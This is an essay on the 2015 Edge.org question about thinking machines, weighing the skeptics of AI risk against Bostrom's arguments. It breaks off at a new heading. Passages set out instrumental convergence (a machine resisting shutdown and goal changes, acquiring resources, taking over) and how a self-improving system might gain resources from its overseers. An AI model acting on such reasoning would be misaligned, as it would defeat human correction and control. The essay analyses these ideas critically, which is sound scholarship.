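# The 2015 Edge question on thinking machines and its skeptics of AI risk

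## The 2015 question, its contributors and the warnings that prompted it

In January 2015 the website Edge.org published 186 answers to the question "What do you think about machines that think?" The contributors included physicists, psychologists, philosophers, novelists and artists, as well as a fair number of people who build artificial intelligence (AI). A few weeks earlier the physicist Stephen Hawking had warned on the BBC that AI might end the human race, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk had given similar warnings through much of the second half of 2014. Many contributors thought the fear was misplaced, while a smaller number defended it. *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Edge's full collection of the answers, is 131,500 words long, or about 700 words per answer.

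### John Brockman's annual question

John Brockman, a New York literary agent, created Edge. It began as the Reality Club, a group of scientists and writers who met in restaurants, museums and lofts to discuss their work away from the universities. According to a press article, Isaac Asimov and the biologist Stephen Jay Gould came to the first meetings, and Brockman renamed the club Edge in 1997. From 1998 until 2018 he asked its members one question a year, such as "What should we be worried about?" The Long Now Foundation's *Edge Question 02018* (2018) traces the habit to Brockman's friend James Lee Byars, an artist who in 1968 launched the "World Question Center", a one-hour programme on Belgian television.

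Contributors answered by invitation, and Brockman invited many people he already knew. The biologist Jerry Coyne, in Why Evolution Is True's *This year's Edge question* (2018), described him as the agent for many scientists who write popular books, including Coyne himself. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, who answered the 2015 question, disclosed in a newspaper column that Brockman represented her too. Another contributor, the internet researcher Sheizaf Rafaeli, told his readers that many of the respondents were Brockman's close friends. In an article that Edge excerpted, the astrophysicist Mario Livio wrote that about 200 people receive the question each year. If that is right, nearly everyone Brockman asked in 2015 replied, though some answers were very short, such as the physicist Freeman Dyson's, which was three sentences long.

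Sources differ on the size of the collection. An early report, Gizmodo's *Edge Asks The Intellects*, gives 182 responses. One reviewer of the book version, *What to Think About Machines That Think*, published in October 2015, wrote of 192 thinkers, while a notice of the German edition gives 175 experts. Edge's list of contributors has 192 names for 186 answers because some answers were written jointly. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the founders of the AI company DeepMind, wrote one together, and three pairs of authors each wrote one. The other extra name is that of Katinka Matson, the co-founder of Edge, whose contribution seems to have been the picture of a dahlia at the top of the page.

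Brockman began his prompt by recalling that philosophers in the 1980s had argued over whether computers can "really" think, refer or be conscious. Now, he wrote, people were discussing how to deal with the AIs that many believed already existed. If these reached "Superintelligence", a word he credited to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, they could pose "existential risks", or threats to humanity's survival. He then cited the title of a book by the cosmologist Martin Rees, *Our Final Hour*, and quoted Hawking: "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race." The prompt does not mention Musk, who had been the most outspoken about the risk that autumn.

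Other questions followed about AIs themselves, including whether they want or expect civil rights, whether they have feelings, what kind of government they would choose for people, and whether people and AIs would extend their empathy to each other. Brockman told everyone that it was "time to grow up" and leave science fiction films out of the discussion.

A contributor could therefore answer the question by writing about rights or feelings, without mentioning the danger. Brockman also gave Bostrom and Hawking's conclusion without explaining why a very capable machine would harm anyone. Contributors who had not read Bostrom's book had to guess at the argument or rely on what they remembered from films, which partly excuses those who attacked a case Bostrom had never made.

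### The warnings of 2014

The book was *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, which Oxford University Press published in 2014. Bostrom ran the university's Future of Humanity Institute, and he had worked on the subject for years without much public notice. Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, helped to change that. On 3 August he told his Twitter followers that the book was worth reading and that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In a second message, which Pasick (2014), in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, also reported, Musk hoped that humans were not just the "biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". (A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the real one.)

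Musk went further on 24 October at a symposium at MIT. In a remark that made headlines, reported in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (Kedmey, 2014), he compared AI developers to the man in old stories who has a pentagram and holy water and is sure he can control the demon he has summoned. The comparison got attention but probably harmed the argument. Bostrom's case does not depend on malice, since it concerns machines that pursue ordinary goals with extraordinary competence, but someone who had heard only Musk could fairly reply that computers have no malice.

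Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and musician, had been reading the news reports about Musk and Hawking with growing irritation. That November he visited Brockman in San Francisco and talked for an hour without interruption, and Brockman published the result on Edge on the 14th. In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) objected to the story people told about the software, not to the software itself. He argued that the story leads companies to overpromise, so that every few years funding collapses and careers end. It also leads users to trust recommendations that nobody can check, because there is no unaffected population to compare them with. Lanier's last complaint was that the story hides labour, since automatic translation relies on new examples from millions of human translators, who aren't paid for them, while the company presents the output as the work of a clever machine. He compared all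 this to a religion whose priests grow rich on offerings to the god.

He offered a thought experiment about the danger. Suppose someone finds a way to print cheap assassination drones, and either an AI or a group of teenagers or terrorists sends them out to kill people. The victims die in both cases, so he argued that society needs to control the drone, the "actuator" through which the harm reaches the physical world, and that talk of AI only distracts from this.

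Lanier's comparison works only because he fixed the outcome in advance. He gave both versions the same drones and the same deaths, so the mind behind them makes no difference. Bostrom worried about a planner good enough to find ways to cause harm that nobody had thought to guard against, and in that case the planner's ability matters a great deal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that works on making advanced AI safe, made the same point. Its *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014), published four days later, compares Lanier's view to thinking that humans rule the planet because of their actuators. Lanier made a stronger point when he added that no existing algorithm could run such a campaign. That was true in 2014, but it doesn't rule out later algorithms that could.

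Brockman had invited comments of up to 500 words, and the page for "The Myth of AI" lists eighteen people who took part. Sixteen of them answered the annual question two months later, and several objections from the January essays already appear on the page. For example, the physicist Lee Smolin complained that people worried about AI offered only a prediction from Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles about every two years. MIRI replied that neither it nor Bostrom argued that way, and that both expected human-level AI later than the leading researchers did. It cited a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists, whose median answers gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070.

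Musk expected danger much sooner. In a comment he sent to Edge, he put the risk of "something seriously dangerous" within five years, or ten at most. The comment soon disappeared from the site, but readers of the LessWrong forum kept the text in a thread called *Musk on AGI Timeframes*. Some people in the thread doubted that he had written it, until another pointed to a news article that confirmed it. The people raising the alarm thus disagreed by decades about the date, so a skeptic who refuted Musk's forecast would still have to answer Bostrom's argument.

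Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, made the comment closest to that argument. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) described a system that optimises a function of *n* variables when its objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*. Such a system will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, because the objective doesn't constrain them. If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be terrible. For example, a program that schedules deliveries to save time, with no term in its objective for how much the drivers sleep, will cut their sleep whenever that saves time. Russell himself compared the problem to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. This is why value specification, the problem of giving a machine goals that match what people want, is hard even when no malice is involved.

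The interview with Hawking that Brockman would quote followed on 2 December. Hawking needed a computer to speak because of motor neurone disease, and the BBC's interviewer had asked about a new version of the system, which used a basic form of AI to suggest his next word. He praised such primitive AI but said he feared what would follow if someone built AI that matched or surpassed human intelligence. In the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he explained that the AI would "re-design itself at an ever increasing rate" and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. This describes how machines might get far ahead of people, but Hawking did not explain why that would be bad for people, except by analogy with evolution, where losing the competition is harmful.

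### January 2015

From 2 to 5 January, some leading AI researchers met economists, lawyers and ethicists in San Juan, Puerto Rico. The host was the Future of Life Institute, a new organisation that the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn had founded with three others. The institute's *AI conference* (2015) gives the aim as finding research that would increase the benefits of AI while avoiding its pitfalls. The organisers excluded journalists and barred participants from sharing one another's remarks without permission. The institute's participant list, *The Future of AI* (2015), includes Musk and thirteen people who also wrote for Edge that month, among them Bostrom, Russell, Tegmark, Tallinn and all three founders of DeepMind.

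An open letter followed on 11 January. More than 70 researchers had signed by then, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, the Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk that Rees and Tallinn had helped to found. Hawking and Musk also signed, though the letter is much milder than either man's public statements about AI. It said that AI was making steady progress, that the benefits could be huge, and that researchers should work on making systems "robust and beneficial", so that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The words "superintelligence" and "extinction" do not appear. Many people could sign a letter like that, and more than 8,000 had by the end of October. Fifteen Edge contributors are among the prominent names on the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015).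 Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence research call* dates Musk's $10 million gift for such research to 15 January.

The Edge answers appeared at almost the same time. The Munich newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* published a selection on 16 January, and Madrid's *El Mundo* published another selection two days later. Someone reading the papers that week would have seen the letter, the donation and the essays together, and could easily have thought the skeptics were responding to the letter.

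The contributors were almost certainly not responding to the Puerto Rico meeting or its open letter. Bostrom writes that the meeting will "just have taken place" when his essay comes out, which suggests he wrote it beforehand. The newspapers also needed some days to choose and translate their extracts. Given the meeting's press rules, contributors who had not attended could hardly have learned what happened there before 11 January. The DeepMind founders, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, attended and signed the letter, but their essay mentions neither the meeting nor the letter. They wrote only that "doomsday images" had become frequent in the media, which they attributed partly to Hollywood, and that they had long urged people to take safety and ethics seriously.

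The warning contributors could react to was Hawking's. The published prompt contains his sentence of 2 December, so Brockman cannot have sent it out in that form any earlier, and people had perhaps a month to write. Many still ignored him. Noga Arikha of the Warburg Institute, writing in *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (Arikha, 2015), discussed robots that might attack us purely as something science fiction imagines. The writer Maria Popova mentioned Einstein, Descartes and Hannah Arendt. Neither of them named Hawking, Musk or the letter, and nor did Freeman Dyson, the DeepMind founders, or the two pairs of psychologists and philosophers who wrote about machine selves and machine emotions. Livio and Rafaeli connected the question with Hawking only in articles they wrote for the press around the time the collection appeared.

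"We did not see the other responses before submitting," noted the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, one of the contributors (Omohundro, 2015, *Edge Essay*). So when a dozen essays raise the same objection, the contributors did not copy it from one another, though they may well have picked it up in November. The psychologist Steven Pinker certainly reused an argument. In his comment on Lanier, he had written that AI dystopias project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and MIRI had answered him by name. He used the same phrase in his January essay.

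### The terms of the dispute

Five terms recur through the essays and the replies to them, and people on both sides often ran them together.

A *superintelligence* is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all domains. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess. The definition concerns only performance and does not specify whether such a machine would be conscious or what it would want.

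An *intelligence explosion* is one way a superintelligence could arise. People build a machine that is slightly better than they are at designing AI. That machine designs an even better designer, and the cycle repeats in a runaway process. Hawking described this process to the BBC. Whether it would run away depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find, and nobody in 2015 could measure that. A superintelligence could also arrive slowly, through decades of human work.

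*Singularity*, the loosest of the five terms, is the popular name for the moment when AI surpasses humans and the future becomes unpredictable. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued for it in a 1993 essay, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later popularized it. In *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, Bishop used the term for the idea that self-improving programs and Moore's law together carry machines past humans at every task. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the Singularity an "urban legend" in his Edge essay. One can agree with Dennett about that idea and still think superintelligence is possible.

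The other two terms are claims about how a very intelligent machine would behave, and Bostrom's case for danger depends on them. Both use the distinction between a final goal, which an agent pursues for its own sake, and a subgoal, which it pursues to help achieve something else, as most people pursue money.

The *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The name comes from geometry, where a position on one of two perpendicular axes doesn't determine the position on the other. MIRI used the example of a machine whose final goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. According to the thesis, such a machine could be more intelligent than every living scientist even though its goal seems stupid, because intelligence would help it calculate more digits and would give it no reason to pursue poetry or human welfare instead.

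The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that agents with very different final goals tend to share certain subgoals. The pi machine can calculate more digits with more computers, so it has a reason to acquire them. It calculates nothing once someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. If an engineer rewrites its goal, it will produce fewer digits, so it has a reason to resist the change unless it expects the engineer to serve its current goal better than it could itself. These reasons arise even though nobody programmed a desire for power or survival, and they would also apply to a machine whose goal was to cure malaria or win at chess.

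MIRI concluded from this that taking over the world would be a good idea for a superhuman AI with almost any goal. Instrumental convergence alone does not support such a strong conclusion. The machine must also be capable of winning, and its goal must be one it can never finish. A machine whose goal is to compute the first thousand digits of pi seems to need only one cheap computer and less than a second. MIRI anticipated this objection and referred people who raised it to Bostrom's eighth chapter.

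## Doubts that a runaway superintelligence will come

People who doubt that a runaway superintelligence will come may think that it is impossible, that it is a long way off, or that humans could stop it. These beliefs have very different practical consequences, but several Edge contributors shifted between them within a single essay. The doubters made four main arguments: the idea spreads because it makes a good story, people overestimate recent progress, intelligence can't achieve as much as people who fear superintelligence assume, and machines can't keep improving themselves unless people let them.

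### The urban legend

In *The Singularity*, Dennett (2015) wrote that the story of AI surpassing its creators and taking over the world has the marks of an urban legend. It contains enough science for listeners to admit it is possible in principle, and it ends with a punch line that makes them shudder. He compared it to the tale that you die if you sneeze, belch and fart at the same time.

He seems to reason that stories with a plausible opening and a frightening ending spread whether or not they are true, and that the Singularity is such a story. On that reasoning, its popularity is no reason to believe it, even when the people repeating it include Musk, Hawking and the philosopher David Chalmers, the "illustrious converts" on his list.

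That conclusion is right but modest. If you were equally likely to hear the story whether it was true or false, hearing it should neither raise nor lower your estimate of its probability. Dennett wanted people to stop worrying about the Singularity, partly because he thought it distracted them from their growing dependence on machines that understand nothing. To show that they should stop, he needs the further premise that stories which spread because they are thrilling are usually false. This premise is the weakest part of the argument, since thrilling stories sometimes come true. H. G. Wells published a novel about atomic bombs in 1914, three decades before any were built.

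Bostrom himself had warned against judging the future by its entertainment value. LessWrong's *Good-Story Bias* explains his term for the mistake of favoring predictions that make good stories, although that doesn't make them more likely to come true. A disaster that kills everyone quickly and without warning is a boring story, so people presumably tell it less often than they should. The bias is therefore a reason to doubt predictions of a war with robot armies, which makes a good film, but not predictions of a sudden defeat that nobody sees coming.

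Dennett also knew of Chalmers's argument that superintelligent systems will exist within centuries unless specific conditions prevent it. Chalmers (2012), in *The singularity*, replied to 26 commentaries on the earlier paper in which he had made this argument. A critic can attack such an argument by showing that one of the conditions holds. Dennett (2012), in *The mystery of David Chalmers*, instead praised the paper as "a mystery story of sorts" and compared its construction to Agatha Christie's. In his Edge essay three years later, he still discussed what kind of story the singularity was and did not name a false premise.

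MIRI's Matthew Graves later gave a rule for such cases that I think most people would accept as right. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski had argued that fear of AI resembles a religion that expects the end of the world. In MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), Graves agreed that a cranky appearance is evidence against an idea at first, but held that it stops counting once you have heard the arguments. Many people have wrongly believed that they could fly, and anyone who bet against the Wright brothers on that basis would have lost. Dennett's essay is a fair example of the tendency Bostrom (2015) complained about in *A Difficult Topic*, which is to reduce any complex new idea to "a familiar cliché".

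### Performance and competence

Doubts about progress were more common. Luke Muehlhauser, who had written MIRI's answer to the Lanier discussion when he was its director, listed his replies to critics in *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks* (Muehlhauser, 2015) and labelled each with the issues in dispute. Six of his nine replies carry the label "timelines", more than any other label.

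The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, gave the most detailed version of this doubt in his Edge essay. He began by calling "think" and "intelligence" "suitcase words", the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's term for words into which people pack many meanings. According to Brooks, people who see a machine perform a task well credit it with the general competence that a human would need for that task.

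Brooks's first example was chess. A chess program lists its possible moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on. It uses a formula to score the positions it reaches, then chooses the move that leaves the opponent with the worst options. By 2015 dozens of such programs ran on laptops and outranked every human who had ever played. Yet none of them could explain why a kind of move is good or knew that it was playing a game. Brooks concluded that they were no closer to human competence at chess, and that they could teach people only by serving as practice opponents.

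Some other contributors were more impressed by chess programs as sparring partners. Pamela McCorduck, who has written histories of AI, noted that the grandmasters Garry Kasparov and Hans Berliner both credited the programs with teaching humans new tricks. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, whose essay appears in MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, added that human play had improved worldwide since 1997 and that talented children from small towns could now compete with those from the best chess centres. Brooks could accept all of this, but a machine that lacks what he called competence can evidently still beat experts and change how they play.

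His other example was a deep learning system, a network of many layers of simple units that learns from large numbers of examples. Such a system could correctly label a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy. However, it computed only the probability that each pixel belonged to a baby, and did not represent how a baby's parts fit together. Brooks thought that it might also label a grotesque collage of eyes and feet "baby". Nor could it identify where a robot should reach to pick the baby up.

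We can set out his argument like this:

- People infer general competence from a machine's performance on one task.
- Existing machines do not have that competence.
- The fear of runaway AI depends on the mistaken inference.
- Therefore the fear has no good basis.

Brooks defended the first two premises well, but the third is weak. Rob Bensinger of MIRI had already disputed it in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), a reply to a blog post by Brooks. Bensinger pointed out that Bostrom's institute studied technology over centuries, so it would be out of character for Bostrom to stop caring about a critically important technology because it was 50 or more years away. Miles Brundage, a researcher at Arizona State University, saw the same mistake in newspaper articles that cited the limits of current AI as a rebuttal. In *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), he replied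 that keeping very intelligent systems safe could be hard enough to justify research even if they were decades away.

Brooks's history of deep learning also undermines his confidence. The method grew out of backpropagation, a learning algorithm that was then thirty years old, and many researchers had been sure that it had no future. "They were wrong," Brooks wrote, though he thought they could easily have been right. He admitted that nobody knew how long it would take to give the networks a sense of spatial structure. He compared people who fear runaway AI to people who see better car engines and expect warp drives soon. The analogy is weak because people are already proof that a physical object can think, and there is no such proof that a warp drive is possible.

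The physicist Carlo Rovelli was more careful than most contributors to separate the question of whether machines can think from the question of how close existing machines are to thinking. He found it obvious that thinking machines are possible, since humans are natural creatures that think and can produce others. But he thought existing machines were "immensely far" from thinking, as far as a drop of water is from the Pacific Ocean, and that any discussion of how to deal with thinking machines was therefore premature. That conclusion depends on how soon the gap might close, and his comparison only describes how large it is.

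Roger Schank, an AI researcher who had spent his career on programs that imitate human memory, ruled out that possibility in the near future. His essay begins, "Machines cannot think." He described a question on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* about the anatomical oddity of George Eyser, a gymnast who won gold in 1904. A human contestant guessed a missing arm. IBM's Watson program then answered "What is a leg?" and lost the point because it had not said the leg was missing. Schank concluded that Watson searched text without knowing what an oddity was, and that researchers could produce nothing "that anyone should be frightened of".

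Schank infers too quickly that machines without understanding pose no danger. Bensinger recalled that in 2012, faulty trading software at the firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes. The software understood finance no better than Watson understood gymnastics. The loss is not evidence that superintelligence is near, but it means Schank needs another reason for his conclusion.

Skeptics disagreed about what had caused the recent progress. Brooks credited faster computers, larger collections of data and new scientific ideas. The engineer Bart Kosko credited the computers and thought the algorithms were essentially old. If Kosko was right, further progress depended on how long computers kept getting faster, while on Brooks's account it also depended on new ideas, which are much harder to forecast.

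### Always 15 to 25 years away

Steven Pinker wrote in his Edge essay that human-level AI is "still the standard 15-to-25 years away ...". The figure matches a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, which Brooks had cited in his blog post. They examined 95 predictions made since 1950 and found that many put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. Experts and non-experts made much the same predictions.

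Pinker argues that people have wrongly announced human-level AI for decades, so we shouldn't believe them now, and so there is plenty of time. The last step is weak, because a bad record shows that forecasters don't know the date, not that the date is late. Sotala made this point in a comment on Brooks's post. He found it curious that Brooks could write that everyone was guessing and then, in the next paragraph, confidently put human-level AI too far off to worry about. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes the AI researcher David McAllester, who likewise thought it more rational to admit that nobody could predict the date than to dismiss the prospect.

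Bensinger compared AI to flight. In 1850 a well-informed person could reasonably have doubted, given the long history of failed attempts, that anyone would build an aeroplane within 60 years. But they could not reasonably have been sure that it was centuries away, because such certainty would have required a good theory of flight. Bensinger allowed that we might instead be like someone in 1750, with a much longer wait ahead.

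Bostrom had also cited the Armstrong and Sotala study, and suggested an explanation for the pattern: a date twenty years away is soon enough to attract attention, leaves time for unknown breakthroughs, and may fall near the end of the forecaster's career. His own dates were later than those in the survey that MIRI had cited against Smolin. He thought the chance that human-level AI would not arrive by 2075, or even by 2100, was higher than 10%. So Pinker's complaint about forecasts is much stronger against Ray Kurzweil, who expected human-level AI around 2029, than against Bostrom.

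Pinker also expected that nobody would have enough economic motivation to build a machine that exceeds the human mind, though he accepted that it was possible in principle. He compared this to the car, whose inventors had no need to copy the horse. A device that drives a car doesn't need to attract a mate. This is a good reason to expect machines that are unlike people, but a poor reason to expect less capable ones, since companies can profit from a machine that solves a wider range of problems, as MIRI's Graves observed.

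Pinker's separate argument about safeguards would matter even if human-level AI arrived soon. Engineers already build safety into food processors, table saws, space heaters and cars without any special moral philosophy. Pinker concluded that they will make AI safe in the same way, because he expected it to improve slowly enough for them to correct mistakes at each stage.

The car is an odd example, since Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, used the internal combustion engine to illustrate the unintended harm that technology does, and mentioned a million deaths a year. Ordinary engineering does make things safer, but often after they have hurt people. Bensinger quoted the computer scientist Kathleen Fisher, who said that researchers work on a new capability first because securing it is uninteresting until they know the capability is possible, and that companies treat security as a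 cost because it adds nothing that customers can see. This is tolerable with table saws, because people survive to improve the next model. With a superintelligence, whether this is tolerable depends on whether anyone could still correct it after its first serious failure, and Pinker assumed that someone could.

He also described fears of AI as closer to the Y2K bug than to the Manhattan Project. The comparison supports his view less than he seems to have thought, because programmers spent years fixing computer dates before 2000, and people still argue about how much of that work was necessary.

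### What intelligence cannot do

*Ask Not Can Machines Think* (Norvig, 2015) is the most technical challenge to the idea that intelligence brings power. Norvig first dismissed the question of whether machines think, which the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had compared to asking whether submarines swim. Norvig added that Russian speakers do say submarines swim. He preferred to ask what machines can do and whether we should fear it.

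Norvig accepted three concerns about AI. Systems that learn can make new mistakes, systems that act alone can make mistakes that a person would have caught, and very capable systems might surpass us in general. He thought that only the last was perhaps unique to AI. To show that specifying goals is a general problem, he noted that the framers of the US Constitution specified society's goals wrongly by permitting slavery, and that more than 600,000 people died in correcting the mistake. His example also suggests that correcting a machine's goals later could be very harmful.

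The last concern dates to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good predicted an intelligence explosion and called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make. Norvig objected that this treats intelligence as a "monolithic superpower". He had recently spent an hour reading and thinking about the Middle East without finding a solution, and he was fairly sure that a mind a thousand times faster would have failed too. He added that computer science has a wide class of problems that no amount of cleverness will solve with the computing power available.

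Suppose the work doubles whenever a problem gains one more element, so that *n* elements take 2^*n* steps. A computer a thousand times faster can then handle only about ten more elements in the same time, because 2^10 is 1,024. A computer a million times faster can handle about twenty more.

Norvig argued that some problems resist any amount of intelligence, and that a superintelligence would therefore be less powerful than Good supposed. That doesn't follow unless power depends on solving those problems. Nobody has worked out perfect play in chess, and there are too many possible games to search them all, yet Brooks's laptop programs beat every human with moves that are very good but not perfect. The Middle East example has a similar flaw. An hour of thought at a thousand times normal speed amounts to about six weeks, and many people have spent far longer on the region. They probably failed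 because the parties want incompatible things, which more thinking may not change. But if a machine's goal were for one side to win, intelligence might help a great deal.

Cegłowski later made the related argument that Stephen Hawking was far more intelligent than a cat but could not have forced one into a carrier. MIRI's Graves replied that anyone with an internet connection can hire someone to do it.

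Tomaso Poggio, who directs a centre for research on brains and machines at MIT, used neuroscience to argue against the idea that intelligence is a single thing. The brain uses rather distinct parts of the visual cortex to recognise objects and faces, even though the two tasks seem nearly the same. He compared "the problem of intelligence" to "the problem of life", which scientists once discussed as if it had one answer but which turned out to be many separate problems. If intelligence is also many largely independent problems, people will solve them one at a time, and a superhuman machine will not suddenly appear.

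This argument assumes that the problems are independent, which is doubtful. Graves noted that people with more working memory do better at almost every demanding mental task, and the abilities that let humans build submarines and particle accelerators evolved for other purposes. Still, Poggio's view had support outside the collection. Brundage reported the economist Robin Hanson's argument that, since intelligence consists of many good mental modules, there is "no one place to improve it", and one project could not easily get ahead of the rest of the world. This is a serious objection to a sudden takeover, but it does not apply to superintelligence that arrives gradually. Poggio himself wanted safety measures and perhaps an international body to monitor the risk.

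The physicist Neil Gershenfeld also expected limits, but based them on the history of technology. Gershenfeld (2015), in *Yes, But*, argued that new technologies grow exponentially at first and then level off, forming an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid, and that extreme hopes and fears disappear at that stage. He is probably right that the growth will stop somewhere, but the early part of a sigmoid looks almost exactly like an exponential and reveals very little about how high the curve will go. To conclude that AI is harmless, Gershenfeld would need to know that it will flatten below or near the human level. In a later conversation with Dennett on Edge, *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, Chalmers estimated that a hundred billion human minds had existed and called them "the tiniest corner" of the possible minds. If so, it would be a strange coincidence for the limit to fall just above the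 cleverest of them.

### Machines that build better machines

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible but denied that it would work like a chain reaction. In his Edge essay, he mocked the idea that researchers are handling "Smartonium", which might explode if they put too much of it in one place. He argued that an explosion requires a system to repeat four steps.

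1. It experiments on the world, because otherwise its knowledge cannot grow beyond what humans already know.
2. It discovers simplifying structures that let it avoid the exponential costs Norvig described.
3. It uses these discoveries to design and build new computing devices and algorithms.
4. It gives the new devices autonomy and resources, so that they can repeat the process.

Dietterich thought that the experiments and the automatic design were clearly feasible, and that few computer scientists believed they had found every useful shortcut. He knew of no system that had done the fourth step. He thought regulating automatic design might help but would be hard to enforce and would sacrifice much of the benefit. He argued that people should instead limit the resources a system can give its offspring, as engineers do every day when they test new programs. If an explosion needs all four steps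 and people control the last, they can prevent it.

His weakest premise is that this control is easy. He knew the objection that a devious system might persuade people to give it more resources, and he dismissed it as science fiction. But a test program stays within its limits partly because it isn't trying to exceed them, so we learn little from everyday testing about a system that does try. People might also carry out the fourth step willingly. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach, another contributor, expected that every large corporation and government would have to build generally intelligent machines or face extinction. An engineer who runs each new design on a larger computer because a competitor is doing so gives it more resources, even without being persuaded by the machine.

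Aubrey de Grey, who works mainly on the biology of ageing, suspected that recursive self-improvement is mathematically impossible, meaning that a machine could not keep improving the algorithms it uses to decide what to do. By analogy with the halting problem, he imagined a measure of complexity, not yet discovered, by which no program can write a program better than itself.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly predict, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a predictor existed, you could write a second program that reads the text of any program and uses the predictor to find out whether that program stops when it reads its own text. The second program would then run forever if the prediction was "stops", and stop if the prediction was "runs forever". When the second program reads its own text, either prediction would be wrong,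 so the predictor cannot exist.

De Grey had no equivalent of this contradiction. He did not define "improvement" or have the measure his theorem would depend on. Turing's result also rules out only a method that works for every program. People can easily tell that many particular programs stop. Likewise, a theorem that no program can improve every program would still allow many programs to improve themselves.

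Kolmogorov complexity behaves somewhat as de Grey hoped. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of text is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, so a program of length *n* cannot, without outside input, write anything with a complexity greater than *n*. But a shorter program can be faster and more capable than a longer one, which counts against his conjecture. Programmers can run an optimising compiler, which translates code into a form that machines execute, on its own source code and get a faster compiler. If they repeat the process, they usually gain nothing more, which de Grey could count in his favour. But because the first run does improve the compiler, he would then need to prove where improvement stops.

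He also anticipated the reply that programs can learn from the outside world, and answered that machines as smart as humanity would have no new information left to learn. This is wrong because experiments, Dietterich's first step, produce information that nobody had before. De Grey conceded that his argument wasn't "anywhere near iron-clad enough to give true reassurance" and regretted that, as far as he knew, nobody was working on a proof.

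A more modest doubt is that self-improvement might be possible but slow. As Brundage explains, Bostrom modelled the rate at which intelligence grows as the effort put into improving a system (optimisation power) divided by how hard the system is to improve (recalcitrance). Suppose a machine does most of the work of improving itself, so that the effort grows in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel and intelligence grows by the same amount each year. If recalcitrance rises faster, growth slows.

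Brundage cited two researchers who doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion. Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it progress much faster, which suggests that extra effort from machines might also matter less than Bostrom thought. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio thought that growing complexity might form a "wall" for machines and humans alike, and noted that whales and elephants have larger brains than ours without being superintelligent. Bengio called all this informed guessing. Brundage concluded that Bostrom had shown an explosion was plausible enough to deserve research, but had not settled the question.

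### When doubt would justify waiting

If superintelligence is far off but possible, waiting is safe only while the time left is longer than the time needed to prepare, so a skeptic has to estimate both. Bensinger wrote that learning human-level AI was 200 years away would be little comfort if safe human-level AI was 250 years away. Muehlhauser, in the reply to the Lanier discussion, had expected safety to take several decades of work and to be harder than managing climate change. Neither number is well supported, but Brooks, Pinker and Rovelli gave no estimate of the preparation time.

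Experts have also been wrong before when they were confident that a technology was far off. Stuart Russell reminded Edge's audience that Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours after the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy. One anecdote can't show that experts usually overestimate how long a technology will take, and Pinker could answer with his own list of failed predictions, which included underwater cities and nuclear-powered cars. But it does show that we can't safely treat an expert's confident estimate as the minimum time left.

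Rovelli made the better case for waiting. He argued that work done now would be useless because nobody knows what the machines will be like. Bensinger answered that cryptographers had made progress on codes that could resist quantum computers before anyone had built a powerful one. The analogy is limited, since physicists already had a precise theory of what a quantum computer could do. Bostrom's reason for starting early depends less on knowing the design. He wanted to recruit talented people so that they would already be working on the problem when it became clearer, which would be useful even if their first papers were not.

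People who believe superintelligence can be controlled have even less reason to wait to prepare, because someone has to do the controlling. The limits on resources that Dietterich proposes and the international monitoring that Poggio proposes are both preparations.

Preparation would be pointless only if superintelligence itself were impossible. A proof of de Grey's conjecture would rule out machines that run away by rewriting themselves, but human engineers might still build a superintelligence one improvement at a time. De Grey also wanted engineers to limit machines to a fixed list of permitted methods, so that the machines could not improve themselves even if his conjecture turned out to be false.

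## Whether intelligence brings its own goals

What a superintelligence would do to people depends on its goals, and the Edge contributors disagreed about where those goals would come from. Several of the best-known skeptics thought that intelligence supplies no goals of its own, and they found this reassuring. Their premise is the orthogonality thesis, one of the two claims on which Bostrom had based his argument about the dangers of superintelligence.

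### What Bostrom claimed

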